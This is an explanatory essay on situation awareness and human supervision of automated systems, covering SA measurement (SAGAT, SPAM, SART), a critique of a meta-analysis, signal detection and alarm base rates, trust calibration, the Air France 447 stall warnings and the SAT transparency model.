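# Situation awareness and the limits of better information in human control of automated systems

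## Situation awareness and what a machine tells its operator

Situation awareness (SA) is a person's grasp of a changing task: what is there, what it means and what will happen next. The term came from military pilots, who used it for the quality that decided air combat. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, took it up widely in the 1990s and now apply it to ships' bridges, cars, hospitals, nuclear control rooms and AI systems. Much of their research concerns jobs where a machine does the work and a person stands by to correct it. That person often cannot observe the process directly and gets most of their information about it from the machine's displays and alarms. Whether they step in at the right moment depends partly on how reliable, complete and timely that information is.

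On the bridge of a cargo ship at night, a navigator supervises a collision-avoidance system that tracks nearby vessels on radar, calculates which will pass too close, and changes course without waiting for an order. The navigator has set the route and the minimum passing distance, watches the screen, and can take the helm at any time. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. The machine does the task, while a person instructs it, monitors it and intervenes. The navigator is the operator, meaning the person who supervises, advises or can overrule the automated system.

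Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. The collision-avoidance system does all of these, and its selection of data matters as much as its steering. If the software discards a radar echo as noise, the echo never appears on the screen, so the software has already shaped the navigator's picture of the sea before the navigator considers whether to trust its manoeuvres.

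Arrangements like this have failed in practice. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See also cite the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft.

### Three levels of awareness

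Mica Endsley, a human factors engineer, gave situation awareness (SA) its standard definition in 1988, and the National Academies' 2022 report *Human-AI Teaming* still starts from it. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant elements of the situation, level 2 is understanding what they mean, and level 3 is projecting their state into the near future.

On the bridge, situation awareness fails at level 1 when a navigator looking at a chart misses a fishing boat that shows up faintly at the edge of the screen. It fails at level 2 when the navigator reads a new status label correctly but does not realise that the system has lost its satellite signal and now estimates the ship's position from speed and heading. Every number on the screen still looks normal. It fails at level 3 when the navigator knows that the system is about to turn to starboard to avoid a ferry but does not foresee that the turn will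 take the ship across the path of a tanker ten minutes later.

The distinction is useful because each problem needs a different remedy. A brighter symbol or an alarm may be enough for the missed boat but does nothing for the misunderstood label, which needs training or a plainer message. The tanker case needs a display that shows the ship's planned track against those of other vessels.

Endsley treats situation awareness as a state of knowledge, separate from the looking and reasoning that produce it and from the decision that follows it. Because people can choose badly despite excellent awareness or succeed by luck despite poor awareness, in her model good awareness makes good performance more likely but does not guarantee it.

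The situation also includes the machine. According to the National Academies committee, effective oversight of an AI system requires awareness of its status, its current and projected performance, and the information it has. The navigator, for example, needs to know which vessels the system is tracking, what it will do next and whether its sensors are working. A machine is transparent to the extent that it shows its goals, reasoning, expected outcomes and limits.

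Better information is of limited use when an AI system works too fast, or on too much data, for anyone to follow by hand, as some do. The committee describes the supervisors of these systems as "on the loop". Nobody expects them to catch an error before it happens, but they may still be able to switch the system off or change its behaviour from outside.

### Measuring what the operator knows

To find out whether better information improves SA, researchers need a way to measure SA. The best-known method is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. On a ship's bridge, for example, a navigator would run a simulated passage. At moments the navigator cannot predict, the experimenter would freeze the simulation, blank the screens and ask where the nearest vessels are, which of them has to give way, and which will come within a mile in the next ten minutes. The questions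 cover all three levels of SA, and because the computer holds the true state of the traffic, the experimenter can mark each answer right or wrong. Writing good questions takes a detailed analysis of the job, and questions written for navigators are of little use for anaesthetists.

In a rival technique, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the experimenter asks questions one at a time, without a freeze, while the operator works with the displays in view. The experimenter records whether each answer is right and how long it takes.

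Self-ratings are much easier to collect. After the run, the navigator rates how well they understood the situation, most often using the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). But people do not know what they have missed, so a navigator who never noticed the fishing boat has no reason to lower their rating. Most studies that used both methods found no significant correlation between SART and SAGAT scores. Self-ratings seem to follow the operator's confidence and workload instead, and people tend to rate their awareness higher after a run that went well, regardless of what they knew during it.

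Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared SAGAT with SPAM across 243 studies. She examined their sensitivity, the share of studies in which a measure detected a difference in SA that researchers had reason to expect, for example between two displays. Sensitivity was 94% for SAGAT and 64% for SPAM. The 94% covers only studies that used SAGAT as Endsley prescribes, with real freezes, separate scoring of levels or questions, and enough participants. Including studies that applied it more loosely lowers the figure to 85.5%. SPAM also intruded on the operators' work in 40% of the studies she examined.

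*Measuring Situation Awareness*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, also finds that SAGAT is the most thoroughly validated measure. But all of its evidence that SAGAT is valid comes from reviews by Endsley, who invented the technique, so the field has too little independent confirmation.

### Does awareness predict performance?

Endsley also asked whether people with better SA do their jobs better, and concluded that SAGAT and SPAM predict performance equally well. Citing her analysis, the National Academies committee points to 47 studies in which SA predicted performance as evidence that SA is critical to performance.

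That count is weaker evidence than it looks. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, examined how Endsley had scored the papers. A paper scored 1 if it reported at least one statistically significant positive correlation between a measure of SA and a measure of performance, half a point if its best result was marginally significant, and zero otherwise. A paper with one significant positive correlation out of ten therefore scored the same as one with ten out of ten. When Endsley averaged the correlations, she included only the significant and marginal ones, reasoning that not all SA is relevant to all performance measures.

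The effect of the scoring rule is easy to calculate. The median paper had 24 participants and reported three correlations for each SA measure. Suppose the true correlation is 0.29. A single test with 24 people will then come out significant about 41% of the time. The chance that at least one test in three does so, if the tests are independent, is

1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 0.79.

So nearly four in five papers would receive the full score, even though any single test would detect the correlation less than half the time. The expected score rises with the number of correlations per paper, even if the true correlation is zero.

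The filter also sets a minimum for the average. With 24 participants, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.27 to be even marginally significant, so the average of the results that pass cannot be lower than that. Bakdash and colleagues recalculated the average for 38 of the papers, this time including all 241 correlations the papers had reported. The filter had removed just over half of them. The mean correlation was 0.29, compared with 0.46 for the results that passed the filter. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that is associated with the other, so SA accounts for about 8% of the variation in performance instead of 21%.

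Their results also vary widely. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which an individual correlation would plausibly fall, ran from −0.19 to 0.66, which means that in some tasks more awareness goes with slightly worse performance. The figure of 0.29 may also be too high, because 14 of the papers left out results from a further 139 tests that the original researchers had clearly run, either omitting them for lack of significance or reporting them as non-significant without figures. Bakdash and colleagues, who found these tests, were checking Endsley's list of papers and did not search the literature afresh.

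In a later synthesis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*, Yuan, Zhao and Jia (2026) pooled 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024 and similarly found a moderate positive association between SA and task performance. The association is strong enough to make SA worth improving, but not to justify using SAGAT scores as a substitute for measuring safety. A designer whose new display raises the scores still has to show that it reduces ship collisions.

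### A cause, or a label for failure

Correlations of this size don't establish that SA causes anything, since skilled navigators may simply both know more and steer better. Some critics doubt that SA could be a cause at all. John Flach warned of circular reasoning, in which we infer a loss of SA from an operator's wrong response and then use that loss to explain the response. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel called SA a folk model, a label so general that it fits almost any error and no observation could refute it. On this view, saying that the crew of the *Royal Majesty* lost situation awareness repeats that they did not notice the ship was off course, without explaining why.

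Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended the construct, arguing that measures of SA can be refuted because they may fail to predict how people perform. SAGAT supports their argument, because the experimenter scores the navigator's knowledge at the moment of the freeze against the recorded positions of the ships, before anyone knows how the passage will end. A navigator can score well and then have a collision, which the circular version of SA rules out.

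The defence works only if researchers keep the results that go against them. If every non-significant correlation is taken to show only that the SA in question was not relevant, nothing could count against the theory. For this reason, Bakdash and colleagues argue that filtering by significance revives the complaint about falsifiability. When all the reported results are included, SA passes a real test, though by a modest margin. In an accident, nobody pauses events to question the crew, so an investigator who infers a loss of SA from the grounding of the *Royal Majesty* needs separate evidence of what the crew believed at the time, such as logs or recorded conversation.

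Neville Stanton and others who write on distributed SA disagree with Endsley about where awareness is located. They place it in the whole system of people, tools and displays, and say it arises from the exchanges between them. On a ship, for example, the radar software stores the tracks, the navigator knows the rules of the road and the lookout has seen an unlit boat. This works well if each item reaches whoever needs it in time, even though no one on board has the full picture.

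In practice, Stanton's approach can come close to what Endsley calls team SA, in which every member has the awareness that their duties require. As the National Academies committee explains, this means it is no help for one member to have information if the member who needs it does not. The two approaches differ in how they diagnose failures. An investigator using Endsley's model looks for what was missing from somebody's understanding, while one using Stanton's looks for the exchange that failed, such as news of a lost satellite signal not getting from the software to the bridge.

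The distributed view works well for finding such breaks. It is less useful for determining who is in control, because all the necessary information can be somewhere in the system while the one person with authority to take control knows too little to do so. To answer that question, we still need to examine the operator's own awareness.

### Knowing when to trust the machine

Even a navigator who understands the traffic perfectly has to decide whether to let the system steer, and that decision depends on what the navigator believes about the system. Lee and See classify the information people base such beliefs on as performance, process or purpose.

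Performance information describes what the automation does, including how reliable and predictable it has been and how well it achieves the operator's goals. The navigator has this information after a few dozen passages. Process information describes how the automation works, such as how the software separates small boats from wave clutter, and whether its algorithms suit the present situation. Purpose information describes why the designers built the automation and whether the operator is using it as they intended. Using a system designed for the open ocean in a crowded harbour is outside its purpose, even if the system has a good record.

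People use one basis for trust in a machine to draw conclusions about another. A navigator who understands the radar processing can expect trouble in heavy rain without having seen the system fail there. Lee and See argue that trust resting on a single basis tends to be fragile, and that trust based only on reliable performance is more fragile than trust that includes an understanding of purpose. They take much of their evidence from research on trust between people, including couples and colleagues, and acknowledge difficulties in applying it to machines.

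They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust influences reliance, which is a behaviour, but does not determine it, because workload, self-confidence and lack of time also affect reliance. For example, a navigator may trust the system and still steer by hand because switching it on would take longer than the manoeuvre.

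Trust calibration is the match between how much an operator trusts a machine and how well it performs. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. Lee and See also distinguish the resolution and specificity of trust. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability; it is poor when a large drop in capability produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. Suppose the collision-avoidance system handles 99% of encounters correctly at sea and 70% in harbour. A navigator who expects the average of the two everywhere judges the system fairly overall but overtrusts it in harbour.

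People who are inclined to trust automation may still monitor it carefully. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, participants who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do, but they say this needs more study.

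Several terms describe how operators respond to automation. Lee and See use "reliance" broadly to mean leaving a task or judgement to the machine. In research on alarms, it has the narrower meaning of taking no action while the machine is silent. Compliance is acting when the machine gives an alarm or a recommendation. Misuse is relying on automation when its capabilities do not justify it, as the crew of the *Royal Majesty* did. Disuse is rejecting automation that could have done the job, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking, even when the advice is wrong.

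All this suggests that designers can improve human control by giving operators better information. Showing a navigator the traffic and the state of the system should improve awareness. Explaining how the system works, what it is for and how well it has performed should bring trust to the right level. With both, the navigator should leave the machine alone when it is right and take over when it is wrong. Researchers already rely on part of this reasoning when they judge a new display or training course only by its effect on SA, which Bakdash and colleagues describe as common practice. The reasoning also offers an attractively simple route to meaningful human control, the requirement that people, not only machines, determine and answer for what an automated system does. It assumes that an operator who gets the right information at the right time will stay in control.

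## How reliable the information is, and when to act on it

No instrument is always right. When an alarm sounds on a ship's bridge, the navigator does not know whether the radar has picked up a fishing boat or a patch of rough water, and must decide whether to turn, look first or carry on. The best choice depends on how well the alarm distinguishes boats from waves, how common boats are in that stretch of sea, and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

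### Telling signals from noise

Researchers analyse alarms with signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that grew out of work on radar. Suppose the software scores every echo for how closely it resembles a boat. Boats score higher than waves on average, but a large wave can outscore a small boat. The alarm sounds whenever a score passes a threshold, so there are four possible outcomes. A hit is an alarm for a boat, a miss is silence for a boat, a false alarm is an alarm for a wave, and a correct rejection is silence for a wave.

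The hit rate is the share of boats that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of waves that do. (People often confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of alarms that are false, which can be a much larger number.) Two measures follow from these rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.95) is 1.645. Sensitivity, or d′, is the gap between the average score of boats and the average score of waves. This is different from the sensitivity of SAGAT, which was a share of studies. Response bias, or c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. It is negative when the threshold is below the midpoint, which makes the alarm sound more readily, and positive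 when the threshold is above it. Both formulas assume that the scores follow bell curves of equal width.

An alarm that catches 95% of boats and sounds for 5% of waves has a d′ of 3.29 and a c of 0. If the shipowner wants it to catch 99% of boats, a technician can lower the threshold. This changes c to −0.68 and raises the false-alarm rate to about 17%, but d′ stays at 3.29 because the radar is no better than before. A better radar could reduce both misses and false alarms. If it caught 99% of boats and sounded for 1% of waves, its d′ would be 4.65.

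The same measures apply to a person who accepts or rejects a machine's advice. A hit then means accepting right advice, and a false alarm means accepting wrong advice. Suppose the advice is right 75% of the time, and an operator accepts 80% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. After a reassuring training course, the operator accepts 90% of the right advice and 57% of the wrong advice. The d′ is still about 1.1, because the operator has become more willing to agree but no better at telling right advice from wrong. The share of correct decisions still rises from 75% to 78%, because most of the advice is right.

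The operator is there to catch the machine's mistakes, and after the course catches 43% of them instead of 60%, even though the course looks like a success if judged only by total accuracy. An operator who accepted everything unread would also make the right decision 75% of the time, while catching no mistakes.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose an alarm catches 95% of dangers and sounds falsely in 5% of safe cases. It assesses a million encounters, of which one in 1,000 is dangerous.

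| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous encounters | 950 hits | 50 misses |
| Safe encounters | 49,950 false alarms | 949,050 correct rejections |

The alarm handles 95% of encounters correctly, but only 950 of the 50,900 times it sounds (about 1.9%) are true alarms. This is because safe encounters far outnumber dangerous ones.

That does not mean the navigator should ignore it. Let a needless turn cost 1 and a missed danger cost 100, and suppose that a turn made in time prevents the harm. If p is the probability that an alarm is true, ignoring it costs 100p on average and turning costs 1 − p. Turning is cheaper when

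100p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/101, or about 0.99%.

At 1.9%, the navigator should turn every time, even though about 53 of every 54 turns will be unnecessary.

If the same ship were in the open ocean, where one encounter in 10,000 is dangerous, the alarm would work as before, but a million encounters would produce 95 true alarms and 49,995 false ones. Only 0.19% of alarms would be true. The average loss would be 0.19 from ignoring an alarm and almost 1 from turning, so a navigator who ignored the alarm would be behaving sensibly. If that navigator ignored a true alarm, an investigator should take into account that 526 of every 527 alarms are false.

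The alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 95/5, or 19, in any waters. With these costs, complying is worthwhile if danger occurs more than about once in 1,900 encounters. A designer who tests the alarm in a busy strait can therefore misjudge how sailors should respond to it elsewhere.

The answer also depends on how much worse a collision would be than a needless turn. If a collision would kill people, a ratio of 100 to 1 may be far too low. At 10,000 to 1, the navigator should turn for any alarm with more than about a 0.01% chance of being true, including the ocean alarm. People can reasonably disagree about the ratio, partly because a needless turn delays this ship tonight, while a collision would harm many people who have no say in the navigator's choice.

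### Checking before acting

Navigators can often look before they turn. Suppose a check is k times as burdensome as a needless turn and always reveals the truth in time. A navigator who relies on checking must do so after every alarm, true or false. In the busier water, checking is better than turning at once if k is below 0.98. On the ocean, checking is better than ignoring the alarm if k is below 0.19. A look through binoculars that is a tenth as burdensome as a needless turn is therefore worthwhile in both places. Ignoring the ocean alarm is rational only when checking is impossible or k is at least 0.19.

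Checking can use up the time needed to turn. If this happens in a share m of the true alarms, the average loss from checking rises to k + 100pm. With k at 0.1 in the busier water, checking is still better than turning at once until m reaches about 47%. So a navigator with ten minutes to act should check first, but a driver with two seconds should brake.

These calculations treat each alarm separately. On a real watch, 50,000 checks would take the navigator away from the chart and the other vessels, so each additional alarm makes it harder to spare time for a check. The navigator may then have no time to check an alarm that would be worth checking on its own.

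### How operators respond to false alarms and misses

In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the monitors of 461 patients in the intensive care units of one American hospital. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day. The researchers examined 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false.

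About one rhythm alarm in nine was therefore true, a far higher proportion than for the ship's alarm in either stretch of water. The figure comes from one hospital and covers only rhythm alarms. Calculating the monitors' d′ would also require a count of the arrhythmias they missed. Clinicians call it alarm fatigue when staff hear so many alarms that they respond late or stop responding. This seems partly reasonable, given how few of the alarms are true. It becomes dangerous when staff treat a patient's alarm like the average one even though it is much more likely to be true.

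Joachim Meyer argues that complying with an alarm when it sounds and relying on it while it is silent are separate judgements. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler tested how independent the two responses are. In Meyer's earlier analysis of how a rational operator would behave, compliance depends only on the share of alarms that are true, and reliance depends only on the share of silences that are truly safe. For the ship's alarm in the busier water, 1.9% of alarms are true and 99.995% of silences are safe, so the navigator has good reason to doubt the alarm when it sounds but almost none when it is silent.

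Two aids with the same overall reliability can therefore call for opposite behaviour. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had four groups of participants fly a simulated drone. One group had no aid, and the other three had an aid that monitored the health of the drone's systems. One aid was perfect. The other two were each right 60% of the time, but one was prone to false alerts and the other to misses. The researchers also tracked where the participants looked, since a pilot who has stopped relying on a silent aid has to spend more time looking at the raw gauges.

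People do not keep the two judgements as separate as Meyer's analysis recommends. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found in 2007 that an aid's misses lowered only reliance, as expected, but its false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance. Rice and McCarley reported the same pattern in 2011. After repeated false alarms, an operator seems to conclude that the aid is bad in general and begins to trust it less even when it is silent.

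One possible reason is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. The navigator who looks up and finds empty water knows at once that the alarm was wrong, whereas a missed boat may pass in the dark without anyone finding out. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* names the obviousness of an aid's errors as one factor that can change how much people depend on it. An operator who relies less on the aid and watches the raw data when it is silent may catch what it misses, but this defeats much of the aid's purpose, which was to free the operator to do something else.

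Designers often set alarm thresholds low because they fear misses more than false alarms. If a missed danger is harmful enough, this makes sense for the alarm considered alone. But each additional false alarm makes the operator less likely to respond to a true one, so a low threshold works less well once the operator's response is taken into account.

### How reliable an aid has to be

Wickens and Dixon suggested in 2007 that an aid with reliability below about 70% may be no better than no aid. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold nearer 75%, which it equates with a d′ of 1.35. People may keep depending on an aid below that level even when they would do better to ignore it. When the aid is more accurate than the person, the two together usually do better than the person alone, but they do worse than if the person accepted every judgement the aid made.

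*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) treats 70% reliability as the level above which people become more likely to rely on an aid, and its experiment set the aid at 75% to stay above that level. This claim about reliance is separate from the claim about performance. If people keep relying on aids that make their performance worse, their reliance is poor evidence that an aid is reliable enough to help.

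The figure also depends on how researchers count reliability. A reliability of 75% corresponds to a d′ of 1.35 only if the aid is equally good at recognising dangerous and safe cases. When danger is rare, the percentage of correct outputs can be misleading. With one danger in 1,000 encounters, a broken alarm that never sounds is right 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the working alarm. The 70% threshold may be a reasonable rough guide for tasks where dangerous and safe cases are about equally common, but it is a poor standard for approving an alarm against rare disasters.

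Nor does a reliable aid guarantee a good result. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants sorted signals into two categories with an aid that had a d′ of 3, which corresponds to being right about 93% of the time if its errors are balanced. In principle, two judges whose errors are independent can reach a combined sensitivity of

√(d′₁² + d′₂²).

A person with a d′ of 1.5 could therefore reach about 3.35 with this aid, and could reach 3 just by accepting all its advice. But the human-machine teams performed poorly, close to the least efficient model the researchers used for comparison, and they used their combined information much less efficiently than pairs of people did. The participants disregarded good advice too often. The aid also gave an estimate of its certainty with each judgement, so a lack of information about when to trust it does not easily explain the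 result.

### Showing how sure the machine is

An alarm that can only sound or stay silent loses information, because it sounds the same for an echo just above the threshold as for one far above it. A likelihood alarm has several grades of warning instead. Suppose the ship's alarm shows an amber light for echoes above its old threshold, but a red light for those that also pass a higher one. Suppose also that 83% of dangerous encounters and just under 1% of safe ones pass the higher threshold. In the busier water, about 8% of red lights and 0.3% of amber lights are then true, compared with 1.9% of the single alarm's warnings.

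A navigator who has no way to check should now turn for red and ignore amber. Over a million encounters, this roughly halves the total harm compared with turning for every alarm, from the equivalent of about 55,000 needless turns to 27,000. It also misses 120 more dangers, so it is better only if a miss is less than about 335 times as bad as a needless turn. But if a check is only a tenth as bad as a needless turn, the navigator should check for both colours. The colour is then no help, because information about certainty is useful only when it leads to different actions.

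Experiments on whether people benefit from such information have had mixed results. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes a study by McGuirl and Sarter (2006) in which pilots used a decision aid to decide what to do about ice on their aircraft. Some pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. Others saw a graph, which changed from case to case, showing whether the aid's confidence was high, low or variable. The pilots with the graph were less prone to automation bias, but many of them made it a rule to reject low-confidence advice.

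Doing the opposite of low-confidence advice is a mistake whenever the advice is still more likely to be right than wrong. If there are only two options and the advice is right 60% of the time, an operator who always does the opposite will be wrong 60% of the time. The pilots had received a graded estimate but treated it as a yes or a no.

Wiczorek and Manzey found that a likelihood alarm with the grades "ok", "potentially too high" and "too high" led to better results than an alarm with only "ok" and "too high", presumably because people could better estimate how likely a critical event was and so decide whether to follow the alert.

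In experiments published in 2017 and 2019, Bartlett and McCarley asked participants to judge whether images made of coloured dots contained more blue or more orange, with an aid that gave its own answer. Showing the strength of the aid's evidence as a numerical rating, a percentage of confidence, or a likelihood ratio such as 39:1 did not help people use the aid better. Endsley and Kiris had also found no benefit from graded certainty in 1994. In the 2024 experiment, participants were less inclined to follow low-confidence advice, whether it was right or wrong.

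The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Automation bias falls when people reject more wrong advice, which they can do by rejecting more advice of every kind. That would shift c, their threshold for accepting advice, without improving d′, their ability to tell right advice from wrong. The rule the icing pilots followed suggests a shift of this kind. The icing study can therefore show a real reduction in automation bias while a study of overall accuracy finds no improvement.

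The tasks also differ. An operator who sees the label "potentially too high" has an obvious next step, which is to look at the process. Someone who sees a ratio of 39:1 beside a picture of dots can only weigh the number against their own impression, and people are known to handle probabilities badly. The estimate also has to be accurate, and designers can't assume it is when, for example, a language model puts its confidence into words. These explanations are plausible, but the studies differ in too many ways to show which is right. The safer course for designers is to use a few grades, each tied to a different action, and then test whether operators reject more wrong advice without also rejecting more correct advice.

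### Air France 447

Participants in these experiments can encounter enough alarms to learn how often they are correct. An airline pilot is unlikely to come close to a stall more than a few times in a career, and so has to interpret a stall warning with almost no experience of it. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The account that follows comes from the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French authority that investigates civil aviation accidents.

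A wing stalls and loses much of its lift when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, which reduces the angle. The A330 did not display the angle of attack to its pilots. Its flight computers normally keep the angle below the stalling point, even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. When the computers lose consistent speed measurements, they switch to a mode called alternate law, which lacks this protection. The pilots then depend on a stall warning, made up of a synthetic voice repeating "Stall", a cricket sound and a light that also comes on in many other emergencies.

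The warning depended on the measured airspeed in two ways. It sounded when the angle of attack passed a threshold, which was lower at high speed than at low speed. If all three speed measurements fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle readings as invalid and switched the warning off. The angle sensors need enough airflow to work properly and might otherwise cause false alarms, so the designers accepted that the warning might miss a real stall at very low speed.

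By 2:10:05 that night, ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust. The captain was resting, and two copilots were at the controls. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60, and the copilot flying the aircraft pulled the nose up.

Within the next ten seconds the stall warning sounded twice, each time for less than a second. The BEA calculated that the second warning should have lasted about two seconds longer and that another should have followed. The blocked probes probably prevented this by making the aircraft appear much slower than it was. The low speed reading raised the warning threshold to an angle of about 10 degrees, well above the actual angle, so the warning stopped. The crew heard only two brief warnings, which they could easily have taken for false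 alarms.

At 2:10:51 the warning started again and sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The left-hand display had begun showing the correct speed about 15 seconds earlier, and about 15 seconds into the warning all three displayed speeds agreed, at 185 knots. But the copilot who was flying applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

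The captain came back at about 2:11:42. In the next few seconds all the recorded speeds became invalid and the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was deep in the stall. Its angle of attack had passed 40 degrees, and it was losing about 10,000 feet a minute. Around half a minute later, the copilot correctly pushed the nose down. The angle decreased, the speeds became valid again, and the stall warning came back.

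So the warning was silent in the worst of the stall and sounded when the copilot began to correct it. But this pattern was not consistent. The warning came back ten times after 2:11:45, and the BEA links two of those returns to inputs that raised the nose. Each time, at least one angle sensor had started to give valid readings again, which nobody in the cockpit could have worked out from the sound. The BEA concludes that the repeated starts and stops confused the captain's attempt to understand the situation, though it does not claim that the copilot took the noise as a sign that he was doing the wrong thing.

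Each time the warning sounded, the angle of attack was above the theoretical threshold, so by that standard every alarm on this flight was true. The system's failures were misses, when it did not sound but should have, first because the threshold jumped and later because the angle readings became invalid. Yet the crew may have disbelieved the warning as if it were prone to false alarms, and experience on other aircraft gave pilots some reason to. In thirteen earlier cases of unreliable airspeed on A330s and A340s, the stall warning sounded nine times. Turbulence can briefly push the angle past the threshold at cruising speed, and the BEA calls such warnings spurious because they need no immediate reaction while speed, thrust and pitch stay normal. They count as false alarms only if the warning is meant to detect emergencies rather than high angles of attack.

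In a wider comparison of seventeen similar events, many crews tended to regard the stall warning as inconsistent with everything else they saw, but not all ignored it. In five of the thirteen cases, the crew deliberately descended after the warning.

Other signals on Air France 447 competed with the stall warning or contradicted it. A separate alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning began, and the BEA could not rule out that the copilots never identified the stall warning amid the noise. The flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show the pilot which way to steer, had disappeared and reappeared several times. During the long warning, its bars showed that the pilot should raise the nose. Their return probably made them look trustworthy, since they were supposed to appear only when the underlying data were valid. The copilot flying may also have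 feared that the aircraft was going too fast. He could hear the rush of air, and the buffeting of a stall is easy to mistake for a sign of high speed.

The warning's silence below 60 knots is the most striking defect, but it was probably not what caused the crash. According to the BEA, by about 2:12 only an exceptionally determined crew who understood the situation could perhaps have recovered. The crew had a better chance during the 54 seconds when the warning worked, but they did not act on the warning. The investigators also blame the copilots' lack of training in manual flying at high altitude and the lack of a cockpit message that the computers had found the speeds inconsistent.

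The BEA recommended that the European regulator review how stall warnings work at very low measured speeds and consider requiring a visual stall indication alongside the sound. It also recommended reviewing the flight director so that it disappears or gives suitable directions during a stall warning. On Air France 447, a silent stall warning could mean either that the wing was flying normally or that the computers had stopped accepting the readings they needed to detect a stall. A visual indication could also have distinguished between these two conditions.

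## How much the machine should show

The designers of the A330 could have shown its pilots more, such as the angle of attack or a message that the computers had stopped accepting the angle readings. But a system like this holds far more data than a person can read, and each new item competes for attention with those already on the display. Designers have to choose what to leave out, and they need evidence about which additions help.

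### The SAT model

Many researchers approach this choice with the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. Bhaskara (2017) explains in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* that the model builds on Endsley's theory of SA and on Lee and See's distinction between performance, process and purpose. It sorts what a machine can show about itself into three levels. Level 1 covers what the machine is doing and trying to achieve, Level 2 its reasoning, and Level 3 what it expects to happen and how uncertain it is.

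Suppose the collision-avoidance system on the ship's bridge recommends a turn instead of making one. Its message could take these forms:

| Levels shown | Message |
|---|---|
| 1 | Turn 20° to starboard to avoid the ferry. |
| 1 and 2 | Turn 20° to starboard to avoid the ferry. It is crossing from starboard and will pass within 0.2 miles, so this ship must give way. |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Turn 20° to starboard to avoid the ferry. It is crossing from starboard and will pass within 0.2 miles, so this ship must give way. The turn should increase the distance to 1.1 miles. In ten minutes it will bring the ship within 0.6 miles of a tanker. The estimate of the ferry's speed is uncertain. |

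A navigator who can see that there is no ferry can reject the shortest message. If the message also gives the reasoning, the navigator can check the distance on the radar and check the duty to give way against the rules. Only the longest message mentions the tanker. The model helps a designer decide what kind of information to add, but not how much. For example, the reasoning could be one clause, as here, or a list of every radar echo the system considered.

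Bhaskara also describes a broader scheme that Lyons published in 2013. Lyons wants a robot to show its purpose, its current task, how it reaches decisions and how it senses its surroundings. For example, an operator who knows that a robot locates emergencies by combining satellite images with data from ground sensors can take over when someone has tampered with the sensors. Unlike the three SAT levels, Lyons's scheme also has the robot show what it has registered about the operator, such as whether the operator is tired and which of the two is responsible for a task.

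Wright, Chen and colleagues point out in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017) that researchers do not agree on what transparency is. Some use the word for what the machine provides, and others, including Bhaskara, for the operator's awareness of what the machine is doing and why. But if transparency means awareness, it improves awareness by definition, and no experiment could find that a transparent display had confused anyone. This is a good reason to keep using the word for what the machine shows.

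### Better decisions without catching more errors

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes a test of SAT displays on 131 undergraduates, each of whom completed 200 simulated missions. In each mission, the student chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send to a search area, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle. The screen showed the weight of each factor, for example 80%, 10% and 10%, and marked conditions such as rain that would change the scores. An aid called the Recommender proposed a vehicle, and the student had 25 seconds to accept it or choose the other. The aid was right 75% of the time.

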